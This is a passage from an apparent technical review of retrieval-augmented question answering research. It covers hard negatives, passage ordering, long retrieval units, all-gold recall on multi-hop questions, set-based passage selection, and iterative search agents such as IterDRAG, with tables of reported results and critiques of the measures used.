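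*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) found no harm in a study of knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo gave models 50 triples per question, always including the ones needed to reach the answer. The other triples were first true facts about closely related things, then facts from an unrelated question.

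The replacement changed F1 by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. This test used four of the study's six models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result was similar on the 48 questions the models could not answer from memory. In a separate test, adding irrelevant facts to increase the number of triples from 50 to 200 changed F1 by 0.007, also within chance. Removing the necessary triples cut F1 from 0.627 to 0.231, even when the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge.

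Canedo's prompts were much shorter than those in the other experiments. Fifty triples written as sentences take about 640 tokens, and on average 23 of the 50 were on the path to the answer. Each triple also names its subject, so a model is less likely to mix up triples than paragraphs of prose.

Gao, Chen and Huang recommend favouring precision, which means keeping hard negatives out of the prompt even if the retriever then misses some evidence. Canedo recommends the opposite, favouring recall, because extra facts do no harm and missing ones do a great deal. Both can be right for the conditions they tested. Gao, Chen and Huang used mostly small readers with 128,000 tokens, while Canedo used strong readers with a few hundred facts. A designer therefore has to run the swap with the reader the system will use.

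*GraphNIAH* (2026) found no significant change in the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on graph problems as the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. The type of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia text, had no obvious effect. None of these fillers looks much like a graph, so the results are evidence about length more than about hard negatives.

### Changing the order of the passages

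Models tend to use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than its middle. Jin and colleagues tried to exploit this by putting the passages that the retriever ranked highest at the two ends. The passage ranked i out of k goes to position (i + 1)/2 if i is odd and k + 1 − i/2 if i is even, so six passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2.

In tests of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo on Natural Questions and PopQA, using both retrievers, this made almost no difference with few passages but consistently helped with many.

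*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that, in realistic conditions, putting retrieved passages in random order gave statistically the same accuracy as more elaborate arrangements. For more than 60% of the test questions, the retriever had returned passages that lowered accuracy, and a rule that moves the highest-ranked passages to the best positions moves these too. Reordering is easy, so it is worth trying, but it is unlikely to make up for a poor list.

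### Longer pieces of text

A system can also retrieve a few long pieces instead of many short ones. *LongRAG* (Jiang, Ma and Chen, 2024) joined related Wikipedia articles into units of roughly 4,000 tokens or more, which cut the collection for Natural Questions from 22 million passages to 600,000 units. The top unit contained the answer for 71.7% of the questions, compared with 52.2% for the top short passage.

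That comparison favors the long units because each has roughly fifty times as much text as a short passage. Short passages contained the answer more often with less text. A hundred of them, about 14,000 tokens, contained it for 89.9% of the questions, compared with 86.3% for four long units, about 25,000 tokens. Any advantage of long units must therefore come from easier reading.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of longer retrieval units to fewer hard negatives and more complete context. On Natural Questions, accuracy began to fall between 100 and 200 short passages, between five and ten whole articles, and between four and eight grouped units. In each case, accuracy peaked at around 30,000 tokens. These curves come from 200 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

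With four long units and GPT-4o as the reader, LongRAG scored 62.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 49.2% for the best model answering from memory and 64.0% for the best system trained on the benchmark. These comparisons are only approximate because Jiang and colleagues loosened the exact-match rule for their own system. The advantage of long units is clearer on a set of questions about research papers, where one whole paper gave an F1 of 26.3% and a hundred short pieces gave 22.6%.

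Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) offer independent support in *More Documents, Same Length*. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. They removed distractor paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles to keep the total length constant. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored 5% to 10% higher on average with fewer documents, although Qwen2 was unaffected. Text from one article seems easier to read than the same amount from many.

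The search still has to work on small pieces. Jiang and colleagues scored each unit by its best-matching 512-token chunk. When they instead embedded each unit as a whole, the share of questions whose top unit contained the answer fell from 71.7% to 23.4%.

### Training the reader on noisy passages

Jin and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer despite distractors. They used 50,000 examples, a quarter from Natural Questions and the rest from tasks such as fact-checking and conversation. Each example included the top 40 passages a retriever found for it.

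On nine datasets not used in training, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the trained models beat the standard chat versions, which also read retrieved passages. Part of this gain may come from style, since training on short answers teaches a model to word its answers like the answer key. The trained models' accuracy also stayed flatter as k grew, which is more convincing because answer style would not have that effect.

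Training with the full 40 passages gave the best results however many passages the test used, much as Izacard and Grave had found with Fusion-in-Decoder. Mixing passages from different retrievers also helped. A model trained on BM25's passages did better on Contriever's, and one trained on e5's did better on those from BGE, another embedding model. Retrievers evidently return different kinds of hard negatives, so a team that replaces its retriever may have to retrain its reader. Jin and colleagues got a further gain by training the models to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering, which makes each answer longer and slower.

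A version of the same idea needs no training. Du and colleagues prompted a model to copy out the relevant text, then gave it only that text and the question in a new prompt. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which was already strong, gained at most four points on a set of questions over many documents. The method depends on the model copying the right text. If it copies a hard negative instead, the second prompt won't include the gold passage.

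## Multi-hop questions with a single search

In most of the controlled reading tests, the experimenters put the gold passage in every prompt. A real system has to find it, and a multi-hop question needs at least two gold passages. If the prompt lacks one of them, even a reader that ignores every distractor may fail.

A designer therefore needs to know how many of the system's questions depend on several passages. One check is to give the reader all the gold passages for a sample of questions, then remove them one at a time. If accuracy drops no matter which passage is removed, the questions need several passages. All-gold recall is then the measure to watch, because finding only some of the needed passages is not enough.

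### Why the second passage ranks low

One HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. Kumar (2026) points out in *Verification Without Sufficiency* that one of the question's two gold passages is titled "Kiss and Tell", which appears word for word in the question. The other is about Shirley Temple, who played the part. It contains the answer, but her name isn't in the question, so a retriever has little to match it on.

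Kumar measured this effect with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen gold passage looks more similar to the question than a randomly chosen distractor. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The table separates gold passages that contain the answer from those that only supply a link or the other half of a comparison.

| Question type | Gold passage without the answer | Gold passage with the answer |
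|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 0.927 | 0.796 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, chain | 0.979 | 0.708 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 0.976 | 0.974 |

The gap disappears on comparison questions, which name both things they compare. It appeared on bridge questions with all three embedding models that Kumar tried. Longer chains gave worse results on MuSiQue, where AUC over all gold passages fell from 0.819 for two-hop questions to 0.677 for four-hop questions.

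The difference between 0.93 and 0.80 matters more as the collection grows. In a collection with 1,000 distractors as hard as HotpotQA's, on average about 70 would outrank the linking passage and about 200 would outrank the passage with the answer. This is an extrapolation, since Kumar ranked only the 10 or 20 paragraphs that the datasets supply with each question.

MuSiQue can also be used to test the cause, because it includes the one-hop questions that were chained together to make each multi-hop question. Kumar used an entailment model, which judges whether a text supports a statement, to look for the paragraph that answers a later hop. AUC was 0.546, close to chance, when Kumar built the statement from the original question, and 0.840 when Kumar built it from that hop's own question. The model could recognise the right paragraph, but only when the question specified the information needed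 for that hop.

A filter that checks each retrieved passage separately and discards those that don't seem to support an answer can work for one-hop questions, but it can discard needed evidence for multi-hop ones. Kumar's entailment model separated gold passages from distractors with an AUC of 0.927 on SQuAD but only 0.643 on HotpotQA. With five retrieved HotpotQA passages, the filter kept only 46% of the gold ones, and exact match fell from 47.0% without filtering to 33.6% with it. These answers came from a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but on HotpotQA the filter hurt accuracy more with a model twice that size, probably because a better reader could have used the discarded evidence.

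### How often one search finds everything

Banerjee and colleagues tested retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top 10 chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the 2,255 answerable questions, but every needed fact (all-gold recall) for only 19%.

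They present this gap as a structural weakness of retrieval by similarity, which can't determine in advance which combination of passages a question needs. But simple probability produces a gap of about this size. Suppose a question needs n facts and the search finds each independently with probability p. It finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n and all of them with probability p^n. If it finds at least one 82% of the time, then p is 58% for two facts, and the search finds both 33% of the time. For three facts, p is 44%, and the search finds all three 8% of the time.

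The table repeats the calculation for the other values of k where it is possible.

| Chunks retrieved (k) | At least one fact found | All facts found | Expected for two facts | Expected for three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% | 74% | 39% |

The measured all-gold recall always lies between the last two columns, as expected for a mix of questions that need two facts and questions that need three or more. A retriever that finds each fact about half the time will show this gap between p and all-gold recall even if it has no trouble with combinations. The designer can improve p, and all-gold recall then rises by a larger proportion than p does. For a question with two facts, raising p from 58% to 80% nearly doubles all-gold recall, from 33% to 64%.

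The average may still obscure the problem of links that the question doesn't name. For the questions that Banerjee and colleagues class as inference, the search found every fact needed within ten chunks only 8% of the time.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a second test on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with their evidence. They hid a sentence in book text saying that a character was vegan, and in some versions another saying that brandade is a fish dish. The question was which character can't eat brandade. They looked for the smallest k at which the top k lines in the ranking contained all the evidence for every test question.

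| Length of the book text | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text needed, one-hop questions | 350 | 2,452 | 22,910 |
| Retrieved text needed, two-hop questions | 1,956 | 20,567 | 202,412 |

For two-hop questions, the system had to retrieve about a fifth of the text at every length, so the amount passed to the reader grew from about 2,000 characters to more than 200,000 as the texts got longer.

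These figures describe the worst case, because the question whose evidence ranks lowest sets k for all of them. A typical question would need much less text. There were also only a few different evidence sentences, and their wording mattered. Removing the pronoun "he" from the sentence about the vegan made it slightly more similar to the question for most of the names tested.

Better ranking also reduced the amount of text needed. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and sorts the list again. In one of the books, at a million characters, an eight-billion-parameter reranker cut the text needed for two-hop questions from 217,152 characters to 21,372. For one-hop questions, it put the evidence first at every length.

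### Whether accuracy follows all-gold recall

If multi-hop questions need all their passages, all-gold recall should predict accuracy better than ordinary measures. Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, tested this on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen reader. They ranked retrieval settings by several measures and used Spearman's correlation to compare each ranking with the ranking by exact match. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

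Exact match had a correlation of 0.76 with all-gold recall, 0.69 with ordinary recall (the share of needed passages found), and only 0.09 with precision (the share of retrieved passages that are gold). A missing passage evidently did more harm than an extra one. This supports favouring recall over precision for multi-hop questions, at least with short lists. The lists in the main comparison averaged ten passages or fewer, so the result is weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of hard negatives.

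Banerjee and colleagues' experiment on 50 MultiHop-RAG questions shows the two measures rising together with much longer lists. All figures are percentages.

| Chunks retrieved (k) | 4 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-gold recall | 14 | 28 | 44 | 58 | 64 | 90 |
| GPT-5, accuracy | 58 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy | 24 | 36 | 38 | 56 | 58 | 68 |
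| Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy | 38 | 44 | 50 | 58 | 58 | 70 |

The three models gained 18, 32 and 26 points as the number of chunks rose from 10 to 200. Each question is worth two points, so small changes are not meaningful, but these gains are large. On one-hop questions, such gains usually end within a few dozen passages. Here, the later chunks still contained needed facts, and the models could use them. However, 200 chunks are about 3% of this small collection and would be a far smaller share of Wikipedia.

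With four chunks, GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly, although the chunks contained every labelled fact for only 14% of the questions. This second figure, all-gold recall, isn't a ceiling on accuracy because a model can also use its memory or unlabelled text. Banerjee and colleagues note that even for well-supported answers, it is a ceiling only if the labels are exhaustive and every labelled fact is necessary.

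### Questions that one passage can answer

Some benchmark questions need fewer passages than their labels suggest. About 6% of HotpotQA questions, for example, require only one of their two paragraphs. A reader could also skip a step in a question meant to need both paragraphs, such as the one about Corliss Archer. If only one passage in the prompt mentions a woman who held a government position, the reader can name that position without learning who played Corliss Archer.

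This shortcut works best when the prompt contains few passages, because fewer of them will contain a plausible answer of the right kind. It is therefore more likely to work with the ten paragraphs supplied for each HotpotQA question than with a search of all Wikipedia. It should also work less often on MuSiQue, because many questions that can be answered this way were filtered out of the dataset.

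All-gold recall is too strict for a question with a shortcut, because the reader model needs only the passage with the answer. But that passage is usually the harder one to find. For the Corliss Archer question, retrieving only the passage on *Kiss and Tell* would not help a reader model without prior information about Temple's career. An evaluation with many shortcut questions should report recall of the answer passage as well as all-gold recall.

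### Plain retrieval also levels off on multi-hop questions

For systems that search only once, the multi-hop results of Yue and colleagues don't support the common claim that, as inputs get longer, accuracy levels off on one-hop questions but keeps growing on multi-hop questions.

The table shows containment accuracy for Gemini 1.5 Flash. DRAG differs from plain retrieval in adding worked examples to the prompt.

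| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents or examples | 25.2 | 30.7 | 6.6 | 19.2 |
| Plain retrieval, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2 | 46.5 | 15.3 | 45.6 |
| Plain retrieval, up to 128,000 tokens | 50.9 | 48.4 | 16.8 | 52.8 |
| DRAG, up to 16,000 tokens | 50.2 | 50.5 | 16.9 | 45.6 |
| DRAG, up to 128,000 tokens | 52.2 | 53.1 | 17.9 | 54.4 |
| DRAG, up to 1 million tokens | 52.2 | 53.3 | 18.2 | 57.6 |

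On HotpotQA, the first 16,000 tokens of plain retrieval added 24 points and the next 112,000 added 1.7. On MuSiQue, the same increases added 8.7 and 1.5 points. DRAG gained 2.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.3 on MuSiQue when its input limit rose from 16,000 tokens to a million. The larger gains from long inputs came from IterDRAG, which searches several times for one question.

The figures can't fall as the limit rises, because each is the best score among all settings that fit within the limit. If accuracy dropped with longer prompts, the table would repeat the score from a shorter one. Part of a rise of one or two points may be luck, because picking the best score from a large grid favors lucky results.

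Bamboogle seems to be an exception. DRAG gained 12 points there between 16,000 tokens and a million, and plain retrieval gained 7.2. But the dataset has only 125 questions, so those gains amount to 15 questions and nine questions. The three larger datasets, with 1,200 questions each, show much smaller gains.

Yue and colleagues repeated the experiment with another retriever on 100 MuSiQue questions, and plain retrieval levelled off again. The plateau is therefore not specific to one-hop questions or to one retriever.

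The best DRAG score was 52.2% on HotpotQA but only 18.2% on MuSiQue. The HotpotQA score is close to the 54.6% that the same model reached on Natural Questions. Memory and shortcuts probably explain part of the gap between HotpotQA and MuSiQue, since the model also scored much higher on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue without any documents.

Gains also level off for different reasons on one-hop and multi-hop questions. A search usually ranks the only gold passage for a one-hop question near the top, but for a multi-hop question it may rank one needed passage near the top and another far below. Raising k brings in the second passage for some questions, but it also adds many distractors, and the reader must then connect facts that may be far apart in the prompt.

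*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) isolated this last difficulty with GPT-3.5 and two older seven-billion-parameter models. The researchers put all the gold documents for a question into a prompt of 20 documents and changed only their positions. Accuracy was generally higher when the gold documents were next to each other than when distractors separated them. Shortening every document to a summary or list of facts made position matter less, but it lowered overall accuracy for the two instruction-trained models, probably because it removed needed details.

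It is hard to tell how much of the plateau in Yue and colleagues' experiment comes from missing passages and how much from the model failing to use the passages it had. Recall was nearly perfect on all their datasets at about 1,000 documents. If recall means the share of gold documents found, the largest prompts almost always contained the evidence, and the model failed to use it. If it means that at least one gold document was found, the second passage may still have been missing. Their appendix on retrieval quality doesn't specify which definition they used.

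A weak reader would make many errors even with perfect retrieval. In Kumar's test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 55.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly by exact match when given only the gold passages, and 47.0% when given the top five retrieved passages. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, the figures were 40.9% and 20.9%. Better selection could nearly double this reader's accuracy on MuSiQue, but it would still get most questions wrong.

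### What NDCG and MRR can show about relevance

Yue and colleagues argue that extra documents bring in noise, based partly on the fact that two ranking measures, MRR and NDCG, flatten at around 100 documents. The MRR formula makes this almost inevitable, as noted for the one-hop experiment. NDCG also gives less weight to lower-ranked documents, so much of its flattening would occur even if the retriever kept finding useful ones.

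On multi-hop questions, MRR also doesn't count any gold document after the first. If a two-hop question has gold documents at ranks 1 and 400, its score is 1 at every k, although the system lacks half the evidence until k reaches 400.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) counts every gold document but gives less credit to those at lower ranks. In its usual form, a gold document at rank i earns 1 / log₂(i + 1). The score is the sum of these credits over the top k, divided by the highest possible total, which is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 for two gold documents. The table shows how much the second gold document adds to each measure when the first is already at rank 1. Recall here is the share of gold documents found.

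| Rank of the second gold document | Added to recall | Added to NDCG | Added to MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |

Suppose every question has two gold documents, and recall rises from 80% at 100 documents to 98% at 1,000. The search finds an average of 0.36 more gold documents per question. Each adds between 0.06 and 0.09 to NDCG, so average NDCG rises by only 0.02 to 0.03. MRR rises by 0.002 at most. Both curves would look flat on a chart running from 0 to 1, even though the retriever found most of the evidence missing from its first 100 documents.

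Neither measure falls when a distractor enters the prompt, so a flat curve can't show that noise is increasing. Distractors increase however good the ranking is, because a list of 1,000 documents with two gold ones contains 998 others. Only a test of the reader's answers can show whether distractors hurt the reader. Yue and colleagues' accuracy curves, which peaked between 100 and 500 documents, are more direct evidence for their conclusion.

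Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of ranking alone by giving four models the same retrieved NoLiMa passages in two orders, one from the embedding model and one from the reranker. The reranker's order gave higher accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons, lower in two and the same in three. Each comparison used only eight questions, half of them two-hop, and the same few evidence sentences recur throughout, so the result is suggestive at best.

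### Choosing passages as a set

An ordinary retriever or reranker scores each passage on its own, which puts the Shirley Temple passage at a disadvantage. Song and Lee instead trained a model to score whole sets of passages. They made training examples by adding distractors to a gold set, removing gold passages from it, or replacing gold passages with distractors. The model learned to prefer the set with more of the evidence or, when the evidence was equal, the one with fewer distractors. The Temple passage can then score well because it completes a set that already includes *Kiss and Tell*.

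Thirty candidate passages can form more than a billion sets, too many to score individually. Song and Lee's system therefore starts with single passages, keeps the best two, tries adding every other candidate to each, and repeats. A fast model does this search, and a slower, more accurate one ranks the most promising sets.

They compared this with a reranker that scored passages one at a time, using two retrievers on each of the three datasets. Extending the reranker's list from five passages to ten changed exact match by −0.1 to +4.1 points. The best set combined with the reranker's top five averaged about seven passages and beat the ten-passage list in all six cases, by 0.7 to 3.4 points. The set model's relative advantage over the reranker tended to be larger when the question led directly to fewer of the needed passages.

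The gains are modest, and accuracy on MuSiQue remained below 14%. Set scoring also can't recover a passage that the original search missed. When Song and Lee gave the system only ten candidates, at least one proposed set was complete for a much smaller share of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions than with longer candidate lists, however many sets they examined.

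## Searching in several steps

When the first search misses a needed passage, the system has to search again with a better query, and the passages it already has often contain the words that query needs. For example, once a system has read that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer, it can use her name to search for the government positions she held.

### How IterDRAG works

Yue and colleagues built this into IterDRAG, an iterative version of DRAG. It works as follows:

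1. The system retrieves documents for the original question and puts them in the prompt after some worked examples.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a simpler sub-question.
3. If it writes a sub-question, the system retrieves documents for it and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes an intermediate answer to the sub-question.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to five times, after which the system makes the model give a final answer.

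For the question about Billy Giles, the first sub-question might be where Giles died. Once the model has "Belfast", it can look up which country Belfast is in, and then which currency Northern Ireland uses. The last query includes "Northern Ireland", which the original question does not, so a retriever can find the right passage.

The worked examples need sub-questions and intermediate answers, which most training sets lack. Yue and colleagues had a model write these steps and kept only the examples that ended in the right answer.

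The model reads the prompt again at every call. A question with two sub-questions can take five calls: two to write the sub-questions, two to answer them and one to give the final answer. Effective context length counts the prompt tokens from every call, so it can reach five million although the model's window holds one million. The table shows IterDRAG's containment accuracy, in percent, at each limit on effective context length.

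| Input limit (tokens) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| 32,000 | 44.4 | 56.8 | 19.7 | 52.0 |
| 128,000 | 52.8 | 74.6 | 24.5 | 68.8 |
| 1 million | 55.3 | 76.4 | 30.5 | 68.8 |
| 5 million | 56.4 | 76.9 | 30.5 | 68.8 |

With five million tokens, IterDRAG scored 76.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 30.5% on MuSiQue. DRAG scored 53.3% and 18.2% with one million tokens, the most it can use. On HotpotQA, the difference was only four points.

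At 16,000 tokens, IterDRAG did worse than DRAG on the three larger datasets. Five calls within that limit leave about 3,200 tokens each, enough for two full-length documents.

Part of the advantage could come from reasoning step by step, whether or not the model searches again. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing IterDRAG with a version that searched once and then reasoned in steps. Both used five documents per search and four examples. Repeated search raised accuracy from 36.7% to 72.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 10.8% to 25.9% on MuSiQue and from 45.6% to 52.8% on HotpotQA. The researchers acknowledge that their step-by-step examples were less informative, so searching may not account for the whole difference. With five documents per search, IterDRAG came within five points of its best score on all three datasets, so most of its advantage did not require very long prompts.

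IterDRAG also found more of the evidence. With 50 documents per search, its recall was on average 21.7% higher than DRAG's in relative terms, its NDCG 30.7% higher and its MRR 39.9% higher. On Bamboogle, for example, recall rose from 63.2% to 73.6%. The recall comparison favors IterDRAG because its five searches can return 250 documents, while DRAG had only 50. But extra documents alone can't explain the rise in MRR from 0.336 to 0.528 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because a gold document first found below rank 50 adds less than 0.02 to its question's score. The sub-questions seem to have put gold documents higher in the ranking.

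### What "nearly linear" scaling means

Yue and colleagues' best-known claim is that accuracy grows almost linearly with computation when designers allocate it well. The horizontal axis of their graphs is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points, and each point takes more tokens than the last.

The next table shows the gains in points per tenfold increase in tokens, using the higher of DRAG's and IterDRAG's best scores within each limit.

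| Limit raised | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 9.3 | 20.9 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 | 8.0 | 29.6 |
| 128,000 to 1 million | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 million to 5 million | 0 | 0.7 |

MuSiQue follows the claimed pattern fairly well up to a million tokens, but each additional point took about 5,700 tokens at the start and 145,000 between 128,000 and a million. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, nearly all the gain came before 128,000 tokens. Yue and colleagues describe the curves for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA as S-shaped at longer lengths, and they report that gains fade beyond a million tokens on all the datasets. They suspect that the model uses very long prompts poorly. DRAG, which makes one call, peaked at around 100,000 tokens, while IterDRAG reached about a million by spreading them over several calls.

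The claim also depends on choosing the best settings with hindsight, which a designer can't do. The researchers therefore fitted a formula that predicts accuracy P from the number of documents k, examples m and rounds n:

log(P / (1 − P)) ≈ (a₁ + b₁ × i_doc) log k + (a₂ + b₂ × i_shot) log m + a₃ log n + c

Here i_doc is the gain from adding one document on the dataset in question, i_shot is the gain from adding one example, and the other constants come from fitting. The formula did well when it was fitted on three datasets and used to choose settings for the fourth, with up to a million tokens. The chosen settings scored 29.3% on MuSiQue, compared with 30.5% for the best settings in hindsight and 16.9% for a baseline that always used eight examples. Predictions from shorter inputs were less accurate at five million tokens, missing the best score by 5.6% on average.

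### Repeated search on one-hop and multi-hop questions

Yue and colleagues ran IterDRAG only on multi-hop benchmarks, so their results can't show whether repeated search also helps on one-hop questions. Two papers from 2026 compare one search with several on both kinds of question, using the same reader and retriever.

In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with two search methods, without training it for either. The model either received the top three passages from one search or used Search-O1, which lets it decide when to search again. They ran both methods on the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues had made, once each with BM25 and two embedding models, E5 and the much larger Qwen3.

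*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) used a model of the same size and a different embedding model, on collections of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 passages. It compared a single search that returned five passages with a method in which the model planned a series of sub-questions and searched for each.

The table shows the gain in F1, in points on a scale of 100, from searching several times.

| | Salemi and colleagues, BM25 | Salemi and colleagues, E5 | Salemi and colleagues, Qwen3 | Gu |
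|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +9.3 | −3.0 | −3.8 | +1.8 |
| TriviaQA | +6.2 | +2.4 | +0.8 | not tested |
| PopQA | +7.6 | −1.5 | −3.2 | +1.7 |
| HotpotQA | +4.6 | +5.0 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +2.7 | +3.3 | +5.1 | +22.8 |
| MuSiQue | +9.7 | +7.7 | +9.1 | +19.1 |
| Bamboogle | +21.7 | +27.8 | +26.2 | not tested |

Repeated search with embeddings changed one-hop scores by between −3.8 and +2.4 points and raised every multi-hop score. With BM25, it helped on one-hop questions about as much as on most multi-hop ones. BM25 misses more gold passages at first, so a second query in different words can find more of them. On Natural Questions, one BM25 search gave an F1 of 33.3, compared with 50.0 for Qwen3's embeddings, and repeated search narrowed the gap to under four points.

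Jin and colleagues found that longer lists of passages help a weak retriever more than a strong one. On one-hop questions, extra searches also seem to help a weak retriever more.

The drop on Natural Questions has no tested explanation. The model may have rewritten a good question into a worse query, or later results may have distracted it. Models can also search unnecessarily. *AutoSearch* (2026) gives an example of an agent that reached a valid conclusion and then searched again to verify it.

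Repeated search helped far less on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue, and in Gu's test it helped no more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. Many HotpotQA questions name both of the things they ask about, so a single search can find both. The number of hops is therefore a rough guide to whether repeated search will help. A better guide is whether a search using the question's words can find every passage needed.

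Results also depend on the method. IRCoT, an older method that searches between reasoning steps, scored below a single search on all seven of these benchmarks in Salemi and colleagues' tests, whichever retriever it used. Gu found that it gained 2.8 points on MuSiQue and 4.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, far less than searching for each planned sub-question. Training also helps. Search-R1, which learns to search by reinforcement learning, gained 12.7 points on MuSiQue with Qwen3's embeddings and 0.7 on Natural Questions. Those gains combine the effects of repeated search and training, which included questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and probably taught the model how to word its answers.

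### When the system finds the evidence and still answers wrongly

A passage can be missing from the prompt because no query would have found it, or because the model never searched for it. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. They compared two search agents, systems in which a model chooses its own searches. Both used GPT-4o-mini and the same retrieval tools on the same collection, but one also kept a list of unanswered sub-questions. If the agent with the list finds a passage that the other missed, some query could have retrieved it.

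The system first searches with the original question and has the model write a list of sub-questions from the question and the results. It then picks an open sub-question, searches for it, records the supporting passages and updates the list. Ordinary code stops the model from silently dropping a sub-question or erasing the evidence for one. The system answers when no sub-questions remain open or after 15 rounds.

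One question was who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The agent without a list found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and then searched for Nell's wife. The agent with the list identified the publisher as Frederick Douglass in its first search and found Helen Pitts Douglass in the next.

Wei and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause:

| | Without the list | With the list |
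|---|---|---|
| A needed passage was never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including answering too early | 52 | 138 |
| The system gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The grader rejected an answer containing the listed one | 81 | 91 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

The number of wrong answers that lacked evidence fell by 148, but accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 50.2%. The list of sub-questions kept the system searching for what was missing, but the same model still had to judge whether a passage settled a sub-question. When it accepted a passage that only looked right, it closed that sub-question, and the system answered once no sub-questions were open.

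Part of the shift comes from how the researchers counted errors, though. When the system with the list closed a sub-question too early, they recorded a reasoning error even if a needed passage was missing. The other system has no list, so they usually counted the same mistake as missing evidence. If all 138 reasoning errors lacked a passage, missing-evidence errors would have fallen from 382 to 372. The true fall is between 10 and 148, at least among answers outside the other two categories. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method may undercount premature answers by the system without a list. Their counts also disagree slightly with their accuracy figures, since 50.2% correct would mean 498 wrong answers.

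The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on those labels, but it varies. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the list raised accuracy from 59.8% to 74.3% with almost the same amount of retrieved text, so the gain probably came from better queries. With another embedding model on MuSiQue, the list added only half a point.

Gu's analysis supports the broader conclusion and avoids the labelling problem. Gu ran a search for each sub-question of a set of MuSiQue questions and identified the first step that failed. In 33.2% of the questions, the system had retrieved the right passage for that step but the model drew the wrong answer from it, while in only 5.2% the passage was missing. Gu used a nine-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer reading mistakes.

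One of Gu's examples shows how an early mistake spreads. The question was whom the leader visiting the country of Steven Spielberg's grandparents met on November 22. In the first step, the model correctly identified the country as Ukraine. It then concluded from a sentence about Pope John Paul II's forthcoming meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev that the Pope was the visitor, and answered Gorbachev. The visitor was actually Gorbachev, so the right answer was the Pope.

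To catch such errors, Gu ran several versions of the search and merged their answers. A small statistical model estimated each run's reliability from signs such as whether every sub-question was answered and whether the last sub-question's answer matched the final one. When two runs agree, their combined reliability is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), with another factor for each additional run. Two agreeing runs with reliability 0.3 therefore reach 0.51, less than a single run with 0.8. This method raised F1 on MuSiQue from 59.8 to 63.0, while a majority vote over the same runs gave 59.6. It took 11 to 17 model calls per question, compared with four or five for a single run.

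### Agents that search by matching text

Some recent agents search the raw text instead of using a ranking retriever. They run commands such as grep, which returns the lines that contain a given string. The model can combine several conditions, read the matches and write a narrower command.

Salemi and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model called GrepSeek to do this over all 21 million Wikipedia passages. Earlier systems, such as the one in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), prompted large commercial models and, according to Salemi and colleagues, could take an hour to answer a single question. GrepSeek averaged 52.3 across eight benchmarks, compared with 49.5 for the best version of Search-R1, which uses an ordinary retriever.

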